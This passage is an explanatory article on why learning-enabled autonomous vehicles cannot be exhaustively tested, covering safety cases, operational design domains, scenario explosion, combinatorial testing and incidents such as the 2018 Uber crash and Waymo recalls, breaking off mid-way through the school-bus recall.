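# Scenario explosion and design assumptions in the safety testing of learning-enabled autonomous systems

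## Safety cases, design assumptions and operating conditions

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a machine that acts without continuous human control and has at least one function learned from data. Most public evidence about the safety of such machines comes from driverless cars, the most familiar kind, but aircraft that taxi themselves and cars that park themselves raise the same problems. Safety testing is meant to establish how often the machine will do harm, and in what circumstances. But road layout, weather, light and the behaviour of other people combine into more situations than anyone could list or test, and engineers call this growth scenario explosion. The case for releasing the machine therefore rests partly on tests and partly on design assumptions, which are statements about the world, the users or the system that the designers take as true, though some may be false.

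The learned component, which can be large or small, is the part of the machine whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, distinguish end-to-end designs, in which a network turns sensor readings straight into steering or acceleration, from modular ones, in which a perception part builds a model of the surroundings and a planning part chooses a path through it. Modular designs are more common in industry and government vehicles. In either design, the automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions.

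### A car approaches a crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works through the case of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing in a British town. A camera above the rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second and passes them to an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each person it finds. The detector is the learned component. The vehicle as a whole has one safety requirement, which is that it must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing.

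A developer can't build a detector from that sentence, so Gauerhof and colleagues refined it. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify anyone on the crossing or within a metre of it and locate each person to within 50 centimetres. It must not miss anyone in more than one frame out of five.

The 50 metres come from an estimate of braking distance. The car travels at up to 60 km/h, and comfortable braking on a damp road slows it by roughly 20 km/h every second. Braking steadily at that rate, it stops from top speed in three seconds and about 25 metres. The requirement is therefore about twice the stopping distance, a margin the paper does not explain. The margin would vanish on ice. If the car could brake at only a quarter of the assumed rate, it would need 100 metres to stop. The range required of the detector therefore depends on the speed of the car and the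 state of the road.

### The safety case as an argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The nuclear, railway and aerospace industries have used safety cases for years, and the UN regulation of June 2026 on automated driving includes them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a safety case in terms of claims, evidence and argument. A claim asserts that the system, or part of it, has a certain property. Evidence is the factual material, such as test results, used to justify the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption.

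A small safety case for the crossing might go like this:

- Top claim: the car stops at the crossing whenever a pedestrian is crossing.
- First sub-claim: at 50 metres, the detector reports everyone on or near the crossing. The evidence is its score on a set of labelled images.
- Second sub-claim: given such a report, the planner and the brakes stop the car in time. The evidence is a series of braking trials on a track.
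- Argument: a car that detects everyone who is crossing, and stops for everyone it detects, stops for everyone who is crossing.
- Assumptions: people cross only at the crossing; nobody more than a metre away from it will reach it before the car does; the car never exceeds 60 km/h; the labelled images resemble what the camera will meet in service.

The reasoning is fine, but Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that such arguments hold only while their assumptions and context hold. Gauerhof and colleagues adopted the assumption about people more than a metre away to keep their example simple. At 60 km/h the car covers 50 metres in three seconds, while someone walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second covers about four metres. A person three metres from the crossing at the moment of decision could therefore be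 in the road when the car arrives. The detector would have further chances to report her on the way, but the car would no longer have the full distance that the requirement was meant to secure. An engineer can find this problem by calculation, without a test track, but only if someone has written the assumption down.

### Operating conditions and scenarios

Some assumptions concern the conditions in which the car drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which the designers intend the system to work. In the crossing example, the ODD is British roads in daylight and variable weather. One reason to define an ODD is to reduce the number of situations to consider. If the ODD excludes night, nobody has to show that the detector works at night, provided the car hands over control or enters a safe state when it gets dark.

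The proviso matters because an operator can enforce an ODD limit, such as a ban on driving in the dark, at least if the car can detect when it is about to cross the limit. The operator cannot enforce the assumption that people cross only at the crossing, because the car cannot stop a child from stepping off the pavement elsewhere.

Testers describe what happens within the ODD as scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather and everyone present. A scenario is a sequence of scenes together with the actors, events and conditions that shape it. Engineers write scenarios at four levels of detail.

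| Level | What it contains | The crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary words | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van onto the crossing as the car approaches |
| Abstract | The same events in a formal language that software can process, with relations between the actors but without fixed values | The van stands before the crossing; the pedestrian is behind the van; the pedestrian enters the crossing before the car reaches it |
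| Logical | A type of scenario whose parameters have ranges, sometimes with probabilities attached | Car at 20 to 60 km/h; pedestrian at 0.5 to 3 metres per second; car 10 to 80 metres away when the pedestrian steps out |
| Concrete | One value for every parameter | 48 km/h; 1.4 metres per second; 35 metres |

Only a concrete scenario can be run as a test, and deriving one from a more abstract scenario introduces assumptions that are easy to miss. For example, the ranges in the logical scenario above exclude a child sprinting at five metres per second, so however many concrete scenarios a tester draws from those ranges, none will include that child.

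### Conventional assurance and the learned component

The established process for making safety-critical software predates machine learning. Engineers start from hazards, such as a car failing to stop for someone on a crossing. They find out how software could contribute using techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. They then write safety requirements, design the system to meet them, verify that the product meets them, and validate that it suits the way people will use it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also describes this sequence. An auditor can trace a piece of code to the requirement it serves, the hazard behind that requirement, and the test that covers it.

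In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly reduced the many software safety standards to "4+1" principles. Safety requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards. Engineers must preserve the intent of these requirements when breaking them down into more detailed ones. The software must satisfy the requirements. Engineers must also identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour not anticipated in the requirements. The "+1" principle is that confidence in each of the other four should be proportionate to the software's contribution to the risk.

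The crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows why preserving the intent of safety requirements is a separate principle. The aircraft's spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow it down after landing, must never deploy in the air, so the software released them only when sensor readings indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. Both devices would deploy if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons; the spoilers would also deploy if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft landed in heavy rain, and the crew had banked it to meet an expected crosswind that did not occur. It therefore touched down on one side only, and the wheel did not spin up on the flooded runway. The devices did not deploy, the aircraft hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people aboard died. Hawkins and colleagues stress that the software did what its specification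 required. The high-level requirement was also sound, but it was translated incorrectly when "on the ground" was defined by weights and wheel speeds.

The semantic gap is the difference between what people want from a system and what its specification states. Conventional software has this gap too, as the Warsaw accident shows, but both what people want and the specification are written down. Developers use a learned component to recognise pedestrians because nobody has managed to write down, in terms of pixels, what a pedestrian looks like. A set of example images serves as the specification instead.

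Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, argue that assurance has gaps to close before AI-based autonomous systems reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They look for the causes of these gaps in the uncertainty of the assurance arguments themselves. The crossing example has a gap under each of the principles.

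In hazard identification, Hawkins and colleagues want requirements that name specific ways the software can fail. These are easy to list for a detector, which can overlook a person, put her in the wrong place or draw the box too small, but nobody can list every street scene in which it might do so. Breaking down the requirements also leaves something unspecified. Gauerhof and colleagues derived five requirements for the completeness of the training data, covering the surroundings, the pedestrians, their distance, how much of them is hidden, and the effects of sensor faults. All five call for a "sufficient range" of examples, but none specifies how much is sufficient, although one would expect a number at this level of detail in conventional software.

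Verification is difficult because the usual measures of test coverage do not suit neural networks. Testers of critical software measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the decisions in the code, but a neural network has hardly any such decisions, since every image passes through much the same arithmetic. Gauerhof and colleagues instead used the log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians the detector misses, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. The rate was 29% for everyone taller than 50 pixels in the image and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, who tend to be farther away. These are poor results, but they do not show whether the detector meets the requirement that no pedestrian be missed in more than one frame out of five. The miss rate is calculated from single images, while the requirement concerns sequences, which Gauerhof and colleagues could not test at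 the time.

Hawkins and colleagues give an example of unforeseen behaviour in a Boeing 777. Its software had correctly ignored a broken accelerometer, but lost track of the fault whenever it restarted. When a second accelerometer failed four years after the first, the software started using the first one again. An analyst checking the design step by step might have caught this, but a trained network has no comparable list of steps to check.

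The crossing example is weakest on the requirement that confidence be in proportion to risk. Much of the risk depends on the detector, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the brakes. More testing helps, but in classical assurance, tests alone are not enough for systems that pose serious risks (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). One way to rely less on the detector is to add a second system. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has a computerised protection system and a separate hard-wired one, so its safety does not depend on the software alone. A car could likewise carry a second, simpler sensor that triggers the brakes. This works only if the two sensors do not fail together, which the safety case must now also assume, and fog can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. Burton and colleagues propose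 extensions to conventional assurance and say that in combination these may go some way towards reducing the gaps.

### Hazards without faults

A detector can miss a pedestrian without any part breaking, just as nothing broke at Warsaw. The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when everything works as built. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from two kinds of insufficiency (ISO, 2022).

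An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers specified. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, so the system cannot process it properly. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor. Either can be present for years without effect until a triggering condition, a circumstance of the particular scenario, leads to hazardous behaviour. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the system's perception, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign and that stretch of road led to the mistake.

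At the crossing, the rule about people more than a metre away is an insufficiency of specification, which a brisk walker triggers. The detector's difficulty with small figures is a performance insufficiency. With a learned component, however, the two are harder to distinguish. Gauerhof and colleagues noticed that their images contained nobody with an umbrella. If the detector then misses a woman under an umbrella, that is a performance insufficiency. But it could also count as an insufficiency of specification, because the images were the closest thing the detector had to a specification and they included no such case. The classification matters less than the remedy, which probably starts with more images in either case.

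ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) lists the four areas in the wording of the 2019 edition: known safe (1), known unsafe (2), unknown unsafe (3) and unknown safe (4). Developers work to shrink areas 2 and 3. When they discover a hazard, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and when they fix or mitigate it, it moves to area 1. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk of unknown ones is low enough. The risk that remains after all testing and correction is called the residual risk.

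This picture is helpful, but the size of area 3 is unknown. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) observes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but provides none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. The probabilities matter more than the count, because a team may move a thousand extremely rare scenarios out of area 3 and hardly reduce the risk if one common scenario remains. To know whether this has happened, the team needs the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the scenarios that the system meets in service. The team has to estimate or assume that profile as well.

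*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes the more basic objection that the standard, although it allows for repeated rounds of experiment, presumes that developers can arrive at a complete enough specification before they release the vehicle. The 2022 edition partly addresses this by adding a clause on monitoring vehicles in the field, but monitoring finds hazards after the public has encountered them, and developers must decide whether to release the vehicle before then. The text may still change, as the British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is current but under review.

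### Looking for reasons to doubt

A safety case that only gathers favourable results will not find dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of. Bloomfield and colleagues ask people who write safety cases to look for defeaters, a term from informal logic for reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false, such as footage of the car driving across an occupied crossing. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, but not enough to think it false. Gauerhof and colleagues found an undercutting defeater when they checked their images against the operational design domain (ODD) and saw that the ODD included fog but the images did not.

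Defeaters can come from public roads, test tracks or simulation. Driving on public roads is representative testing, in which the test cases follow the operational profile, only if the roads and weather match those of later service. The coverage of a scenario catalogue is the share of a defined set of scenarios that the tests have exercised, but that set may be incomplete. Simulation depends on simulator fidelity, or how closely its results match those in the real world for the purpose at hand. The questions to ask about any learning-enabled autonomous system are therefore which assumptions its safety case needs and what evidence could show them false.

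## Why the possible scenarios cannot all be tested

The logical scenario at the pedestrian crossing has three parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's distance from her when she steps out. Ten values of each give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 concrete scenarios. At one second per scenario, a simulator runs them all in about 17 minutes.

The tester might add nine more parameters to these three: the pedestrian's height, the brightness of her clothes, the point where she enters the crossing, the height of the parked van, its distance from the crossing, the elevation and direction of the sun, the rain, and the grip of the road. With ten values each, the twelve parameters give 10^12 concrete scenarios. At one second per scenario, 10,000 computers running continuously would need 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years. This would cover only one logical scenario for one version of the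 software, which the developers would have replaced long before the tests finished.

Buying more computers doesn't help much, because k parameters with v values each give v^k scenarios. Adding a thirteenth parameter raises the 3.2 years to 32. Trying twenty values instead of ten for each of the twelve parameters multiplies the work by 2^12, which takes about 13,000 years. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a test space built from crash records with only four parameters, two of them vehicle speeds. The step sizes used gave 60,480 concrete scenarios, and halving all four steps would give nearly a million.

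### Other road users and the passage of time

The scenario so far has one pedestrian, who walks at a constant speed. Suppose each additional road user adds four parameters: position along the road, position across it, speed, and starting time. Three more people would then double the total number of parameters from twelve to 24.

People can also change what they do during a scenario. If a pedestrian can keep her pace, speed up or slow down at the start of each second, she has 3^10 = 59,049 possible courses of action over ten seconds. For two pedestrians, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

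Other road users act partly in response to the car. A pedestrian may walk on if the car brakes early, but jump back into the path of a cyclist if it brakes late. A tester can avoid this branching by scripting the pedestrian's every step, but then she doesn't react to the car. If she does react, a new version of the software that brakes half a second sooner will meet different situations from that moment on, and the old results may no longer apply. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) concludes that events can unfold in too many ways to explore them all. Even fixed features of the road are hard to cover, since a car that follows random routes is unlikely to meet enough roundabouts.

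Formal methods try to prove mathematically that a system is safe by searching all its possible states for dangerous ones, without running each as a separate test. But they still have to deal with the same states, and Ellis and colleagues note that the explosion in the number of states makes these methods hard to scale.

### Between the grid points

Speed, distance and the angle of the sun can each take infinitely many values. A tester has to discretise them, which means choosing a finite set of values to represent the whole range. The scenario does not determine how many values to use, and the choice can change the result.

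*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) describes simulations of a car approaching a T-junction where a truck blocks the road. The simulations varied the car's speed and the time to collision, which is how long the car has before it hits the truck if nothing changes. A coarse grid of 25 simulations showed roughly where the car could avoid the truck and where it could not. A fine grid of 1,165 simulations showed that the coarse grid had misplaced the boundary by up to half a second, which is about seven metres of road at 50 km/h.

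The fine grid also showed a narrow region, 22 of the 1,165 cells (1.9%), in which the car could no longer avoid a collision but could still make it less severe. If a tester had run 25 simulations at random points instead, there would have been a 62% chance that none fell in this region. Arab and colleagues report 100% coverage of the parameter space, but that figure refers to the cells of their own grid, in which the truck always moved at 10 km/h.

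A test grid is more likely to miss a failure region that is narrow in several parameters at once. Suppose that sunlight reflected from a wet road blinds the detector only within a small range of sun elevations, car speeds and pedestrian positions, and that each range is a fifth as wide as the gap between grid points. The chance that a grid point falls inside all three ranges is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.8%. With ten values per parameter, the region fills eight millionths of the scenario space. A fleet that met this scenario 100,000 times a day, with conditions spread evenly, would still encounter the blinding conditions five or six times a week.

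If the tester knew which three parameters mattered, she could find the region by trying fifty values of each, which would take 125,000 simulations. Since she doesn't know, she would have to try fifty values of all twelve, and simulating those 50^12 scenarios would take the same 10,000 computers about 770 million years.

Testers usually rely on smoothness, the assumption that a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the result. This is reasonable for braking. A car's stopping distance is v²/2μg, where v is its speed, μ the friction of the road and g the acceleration due to gravity, so a car that stops in time from 50 km/h will also stop in time from 45. A learned detector has no such formula. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, point out that learned classifiers can go wrong after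 minor changes to their input, so smoothness needs separate evidence. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, report that earlier work has shown that smoothness between grid points does not hold in general, and that a survey of the field found no method of assuring it.

Another approach is to place more grid points around the parameter values that are most common in real traffic, which makes the tests more like ordinary driving. But as Neurohr and colleagues observe, this assumes that the most likely scenarios matter most for safety, and the method may leave out a rare combination that ends in a crash.

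### The open world

The grid varies only the parameters that somebody thought to list. If the list leaves out umbrellas, which were also missing from the pedestrian detector's images, even a finer grid will not include them. The machine works in surroundings that nobody has completely described, which engineers call the open-world problem. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to write a scenario description that covers every real-world influence.

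The list of scenarios to test can come from experts or from recorded driving. According to Neurohr and colleagues, systematic methods can bring the experts' list closer to the scenarios that matter, but cannot guarantee that it is complete. Recordings contain only what the sensors could detect in the places where someone drove. A list can also go out of date before the car goes on sale, as new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, and human drivers adapt to automated cars.

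Testers can miss a scenario even when everything in it is common. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many dangerous surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He might have driven between them, but something looked odd and he slowed down. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin for him to see.

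Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and found that the usual way to limit the problem is to restrict the operational design domain. In the twelve-parameter example, ruling out half the values of three parameters divides the number of scenarios by eight, which reduces the 3.2 years to about five months. This assumes that the designers can say where the domain ends. Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines a domain completely, and it is especially hard to decide which behaviour by other people belongs in it. An automated car should cope with some bad driving and careless walking. If it hits a cyclist riding the wrong way down a street, the designers may call that a weakness of the car or an event outside its domain, and the boundary between the two is vague.

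### The heavy tail

The danger from unlisted situations depends on how the risk is spread among them. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two hypothetical cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. In both, its developers drive it for a billion miles and fix whatever they find.

| | A few common types of surprise | Many rare types of surprise |
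|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between encounters with any one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Average distance between surprises before testing | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| What a billion test miles reveal | Every type, about ten times each | About 1% of the types |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long: with luck, no faults remain | 1.01 million miles |

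The developers see about 1,000 surprises whether there are a few common types or many rare ones, but they can tell the two cases apart by how often surprises repeat. A few common types keep recurring, whereas with many rare types almost every surprise is new. In the second case, the developers would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises, even if they fixed each type the first time they met it.

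A distribution has a heavy tail when a huge number of rare events together make up a substantial share of the total. Real traffic might well be a mixture of the two cases. Suppose half the surprises come from 50 common types and half from 50,000 rare ones, with the same frequencies per type as in the table. The first billion miles of testing roughly double the distance between surprises, from 1 million miles to 2.02 million. The second billion raise it only to 2.04 million, because by then the common types are gone and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the rare ones. A developer who extrapolated from the first billion miles would greatly overestimate the gain from the second.

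It is uncertain whether surprises in real traffic follow a heavy-tailed distribution, and Koopman's slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a distribution could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. It concludes that the car must also be able to detect surprises and stay safe when they occur. The arithmetic optimistically assumes that every fix works, but Koopman notes that retraining a learned system on a situation it has mishandled sometimes fails to correct the fault.

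### Testing combinations of a few factors

The tail concerns situations missing from the list. For those on it, there is a much cheaper method than trying every combination. Take three parameters with two values each: the road is dry or wet, the light is full or fading, and the pedestrian walks or runs. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

- dry road, full light, walking
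- dry road, fading light, running
- wet road, full light, running
- wet road, fading light, walking

A set of tests like this is a covering array. It includes every combination of values for any t parameters, and here t is 2. If a wet road and fading light together are enough to make the car fail, the fourth test will expose the failure. But no test combines these two conditions with a pedestrian running across the road, so the array will miss a failure that needs all three.

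The saving grows with the number of parameters because each test covers more pairs. With twelve parameters, each test covers 66. However, any two parameters with ten values each have 100 combinations, and a test can include only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests. By the same reasoning, covering all triples takes at least 1,000.

| Parameters combined | Fewest possible tests | Time on one computer at one second each |
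|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | Under 2 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | About 12 days |
| 12 (every combination) | 10^12 | About 32,000 years |

Real covering arrays are somewhat larger than the minimum. For 20 parameters with ten values each, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) cite a method that covers all pairs of values in 180 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 10^20.

The method assumes that few factors jointly cause a failure, and for conventional software the evidence for this is good. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one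 or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. *Our Research Program*, a web page from NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn works, gives the same limit of six for nearly all failures in thousands of reports.

These figures may slightly overstate how well the method works. A failure that needs ten conditions is hard to reproduce, so it is less likely to appear in a report that lists its causes. Of the 342 recalls, only the 109 with enough detail were analyzed. Pairwise tests were also less effective on some of the software that Kuhn and colleagues reviewed. In a planning system for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, they caught more than 80% of the faults in the planning itself but only about half of those in the planner's engine and interfaces.

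Driving also does not fit well with two conditions that Kuhn and colleagues attach to their result, that the inputs should have a small set of separate values and that the software should not depend on complex sequences of events. Testers have to group continuous inputs into classes and assume that software that handles one value correctly will handle the rest of the class. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes how testers do this for driving scenarios. A covering array selects intervals, random sampling picks a number from each interval, and a clustering program groups the results so that the centre of each group can serve as the test. Each step uses one case to represent nearby cases, so the method still relies on smoothness.

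The limit of six interacting factors does not necessarily carry over to learned components either. *TestifAI* (2026) describes low-order interaction as an assumption of combinatorial testing, and notes that the method has so far been used in deep learning to produce varied tests rather than to predict how factors interact. Some detector failures do seem to need only two factors. In one of Koopman's examples, a system overlooks a person standing next to a light pole. A covering array would find that failure as long as the tested factors included light poles.

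### Testing the parts separately

Functional decomposition also shrinks the space by splitting the driving task into parts and testing each with only the parameters that affect it. The angle of the sun matters a great deal when testing a camera, but a planner that receives a list of objects and their positions can be tested without it.

In 2019, Amersbach and Winner estimated how far the number of tests could be reduced for a system that drives itself on motorways. They used nine logical scenarios, eight from a German research project and one modelled on a 2016 Tesla accident in Switzerland. Testing every combination of the scenarios' parameters would have required around 10^31 tests. They therefore assumed that the tests would only need to cover every combination of values for any t parameters. To estimate the number of tests, they took the t parameters with the most values and multiplied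 those numbers of values together. Nobody had data on how many factors it takes to make an automated car fail, so they set t to three for the best case and ten for the worst.

They then divided the driving function into layers, such as detecting objects, classifying them, predicting their movements, planning and carrying out the manoeuvre. Three effects reduced the number of tests:

- Each layer has fewer parameters than the whole system. This saved about half the tests when the required coverage was high, but added tests when it was low.
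- A simpler part should need fewer factors to make it fail, so its tests can cover smaller combinations. Reducing t by one saved about a factor of ten.
- Similar scenarios can share one set of perception tests. This saved more than half when the required coverage was low, but added tests when it reached nine parameters or more.

Together these effects cut the number of tests for combinations of three factors from 6.8 million to 50,000, or about 130-fold. For combinations of ten, they cut it from 670 trillion to 31 trillion, or about 20-fold. At one second each on 10,000 computers, 31 trillion tests would still take nearly a century. The guess about how many factors cause a failure affects the number of tests far more than the decomposition does, since going from three to ten multiplies the original number by about 100 million.

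Amersbach and Winner call their choice of parameters and step sizes "slightly arbitrary", though they expect it to affect the absolute numbers more than the relative saving. They also say that the claim that separate tests can replace tests of the complete system still needs proof. Part of the saving assumes that simpler parts need less coverage, which they lacked the data to check.

Decomposition assumes that testers can judge each part without the others, and at the crossing this could go wrong in two ways. A detector that loses a pedestrian for a single frame fails its test, but the software that tracks objects from frame to frame will probably fill the gap, so the car does nothing wrong. Conversely, a planner may pass every test with accurate positions and then brake too late when the detector places the pedestrian slightly to the left in one frame and slightly to the right in the next.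 The car then fails to stop even though each part has met its requirement, which for the detector allows 50 centimetres of error.

Redundant parts, such as a camera backed up by a laser scanner, raise a similar difficulty. ISO 21448 allows less testing of each part if the two work independently, but Betschinske and colleagues say testers must verify this independence. Suppose each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. But suppose all the misses happen in fog, which occurs in a tenth of encounters. Each sensor then misses one person in 100 in fog. Even if their misses within the fog are independent, both will miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters overall, ten times the rate calculated by assuming full independence.

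For an end-to-end design, the question of separate tests hardly arises, because it has no distinct perception and planning parts to divide.

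## How design assumptions fail in service

Each way of reducing the number of tests adds an assumption to the safety case, for example that two sensors fail independently. Designers make other assumptions without noticing. Sorting assumptions by subject makes it easier to look for missing ones.

| Subject | An assumption | How it can turn out false |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The road has enough grip for the car to stop in 25 metres | Ice |
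| Other road users | People cross only at the crossing | Someone crosses farther along |
| Sensors | The camera and the laser scanner do not fail together | Fog |
| Interactions between functions | The planner copes with small errors in a pedestrian's position | The errors alternate from left to right, and the car brakes late |
| Human support | A person who is asked for help answers correctly and in time | The person misreads the picture or is busy |
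| Stability over time | Last month's test results hold for this month's software | An update changes how the car predicts other people's movements |

Engineers can check assumptions about the environment, other road users and sensors against weather records, traffic recordings and trials. Assumptions about how functions interact are harder to find, because each function may do what its designers intended.

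Much of the public evidence about such failures comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Manufacturers that recall vehicles over safety defects in the United States file reports with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a driverless car, the recall is often a software update. Waymo's reports on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction describe what the cars did, how the company responded and what it changed. They don't list design assumptions, and Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank in all three. Outsiders therefore have to infer the assumption from the car's behaviour and the remedy.

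### A pedestrian away from the crossing

An older case shows what can happen when a design leaves out people who cross outside crosswalks. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

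The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at roughly 20 metres per second (45 mph), so it was more than 100 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, which it needed to predict where she was going. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

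About 1.2 seconds before the impact, Uber's software detected that the pedestrian was in the car's path. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, and they had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving. This left the safety operator to respond, but the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

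After the crash, Uber removed the delay, changed the software to keep an object's tracking record when its classification changed, and put a second person back in the car. In a simulation of the crash, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The developers already knew the scenario, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians.

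### Writing down what other people may do

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, is meant to make assumptions about other road users explicit. It applies to safety-related models, the parts of an automated driving system that determine whether a situation is dangerous and what response would be safe. For common situations, such as following another car or passing something that blocks the view, the standard lists the quantities that the developer must make an assumption about, but does not set their values. These quantities include how fast other road users may move, how hard they may brake or accelerate, and how long they may take to respond.

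The choice of values matters a great deal. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017, uses such bounds to calculate a safe following distance. In a simplified version, two cars travel at the same speed *v*, and the rear car doesn't accelerate before it starts to brake. The gap it needs is

gap = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* − *v*²/2*b*

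where *t* is the rear car's response time, *a* is its own braking, and *b* is the hardest braking that the designers assume of the car in front. The table gives the gap at 72 km/h for a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s².

| Assumed braking of the car in front | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 10 metres |
| 8 m/s² | 18 metres |
| 10 m/s² | 23 metres |
| It hits something and stops at once | 43 metres |

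A car that keeps 18 metres behind is safe as long as the car in front brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If the car in front runs into a stationary lorry, it can slow down faster than that, and 18 metres may not be enough. Designers could allow for this by making the car keep 43 metres behind, but other drivers would probably pull into the gap.

Hidden pedestrians pose the same difficulty. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, which opened an investigation, Waymo reported minor injuries. Suppose a car's path runs 1.5 metres from the side of a parked SUV and a child runs out at three metres per second. The child is in the path half a second after coming into view, about the time the car needs to start braking. If designers assume that a child might run out like this from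 behind any parked vehicle, the car will crawl down most streets. If they assume that the child would move more slowly, or that nobody is there, they accept that the car will sometimes hit someone.

Bounds on movement are also of little use if the car misclassifies what it detects. If the Uber car had used different bounds for vehicles and pedestrians, it would have applied the wrong ones to Herzberg for part of the approach. Some duties have little to do with movement. Drivers must stop for a stationary school bus with its red lights flashing because children may be about to cross, even though the bus is within any limit on speed or braking.

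### The school-bus recall

Waymo designed its cars to stop for school buses, but also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted for 3,067 vehicles, describes how these two aims came into conflict:

1. A car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
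2. The software predicted what the vehicles around it were about to do.
3. From this prediction it calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car drove on to clear the way, although the bus was still showing its signals.

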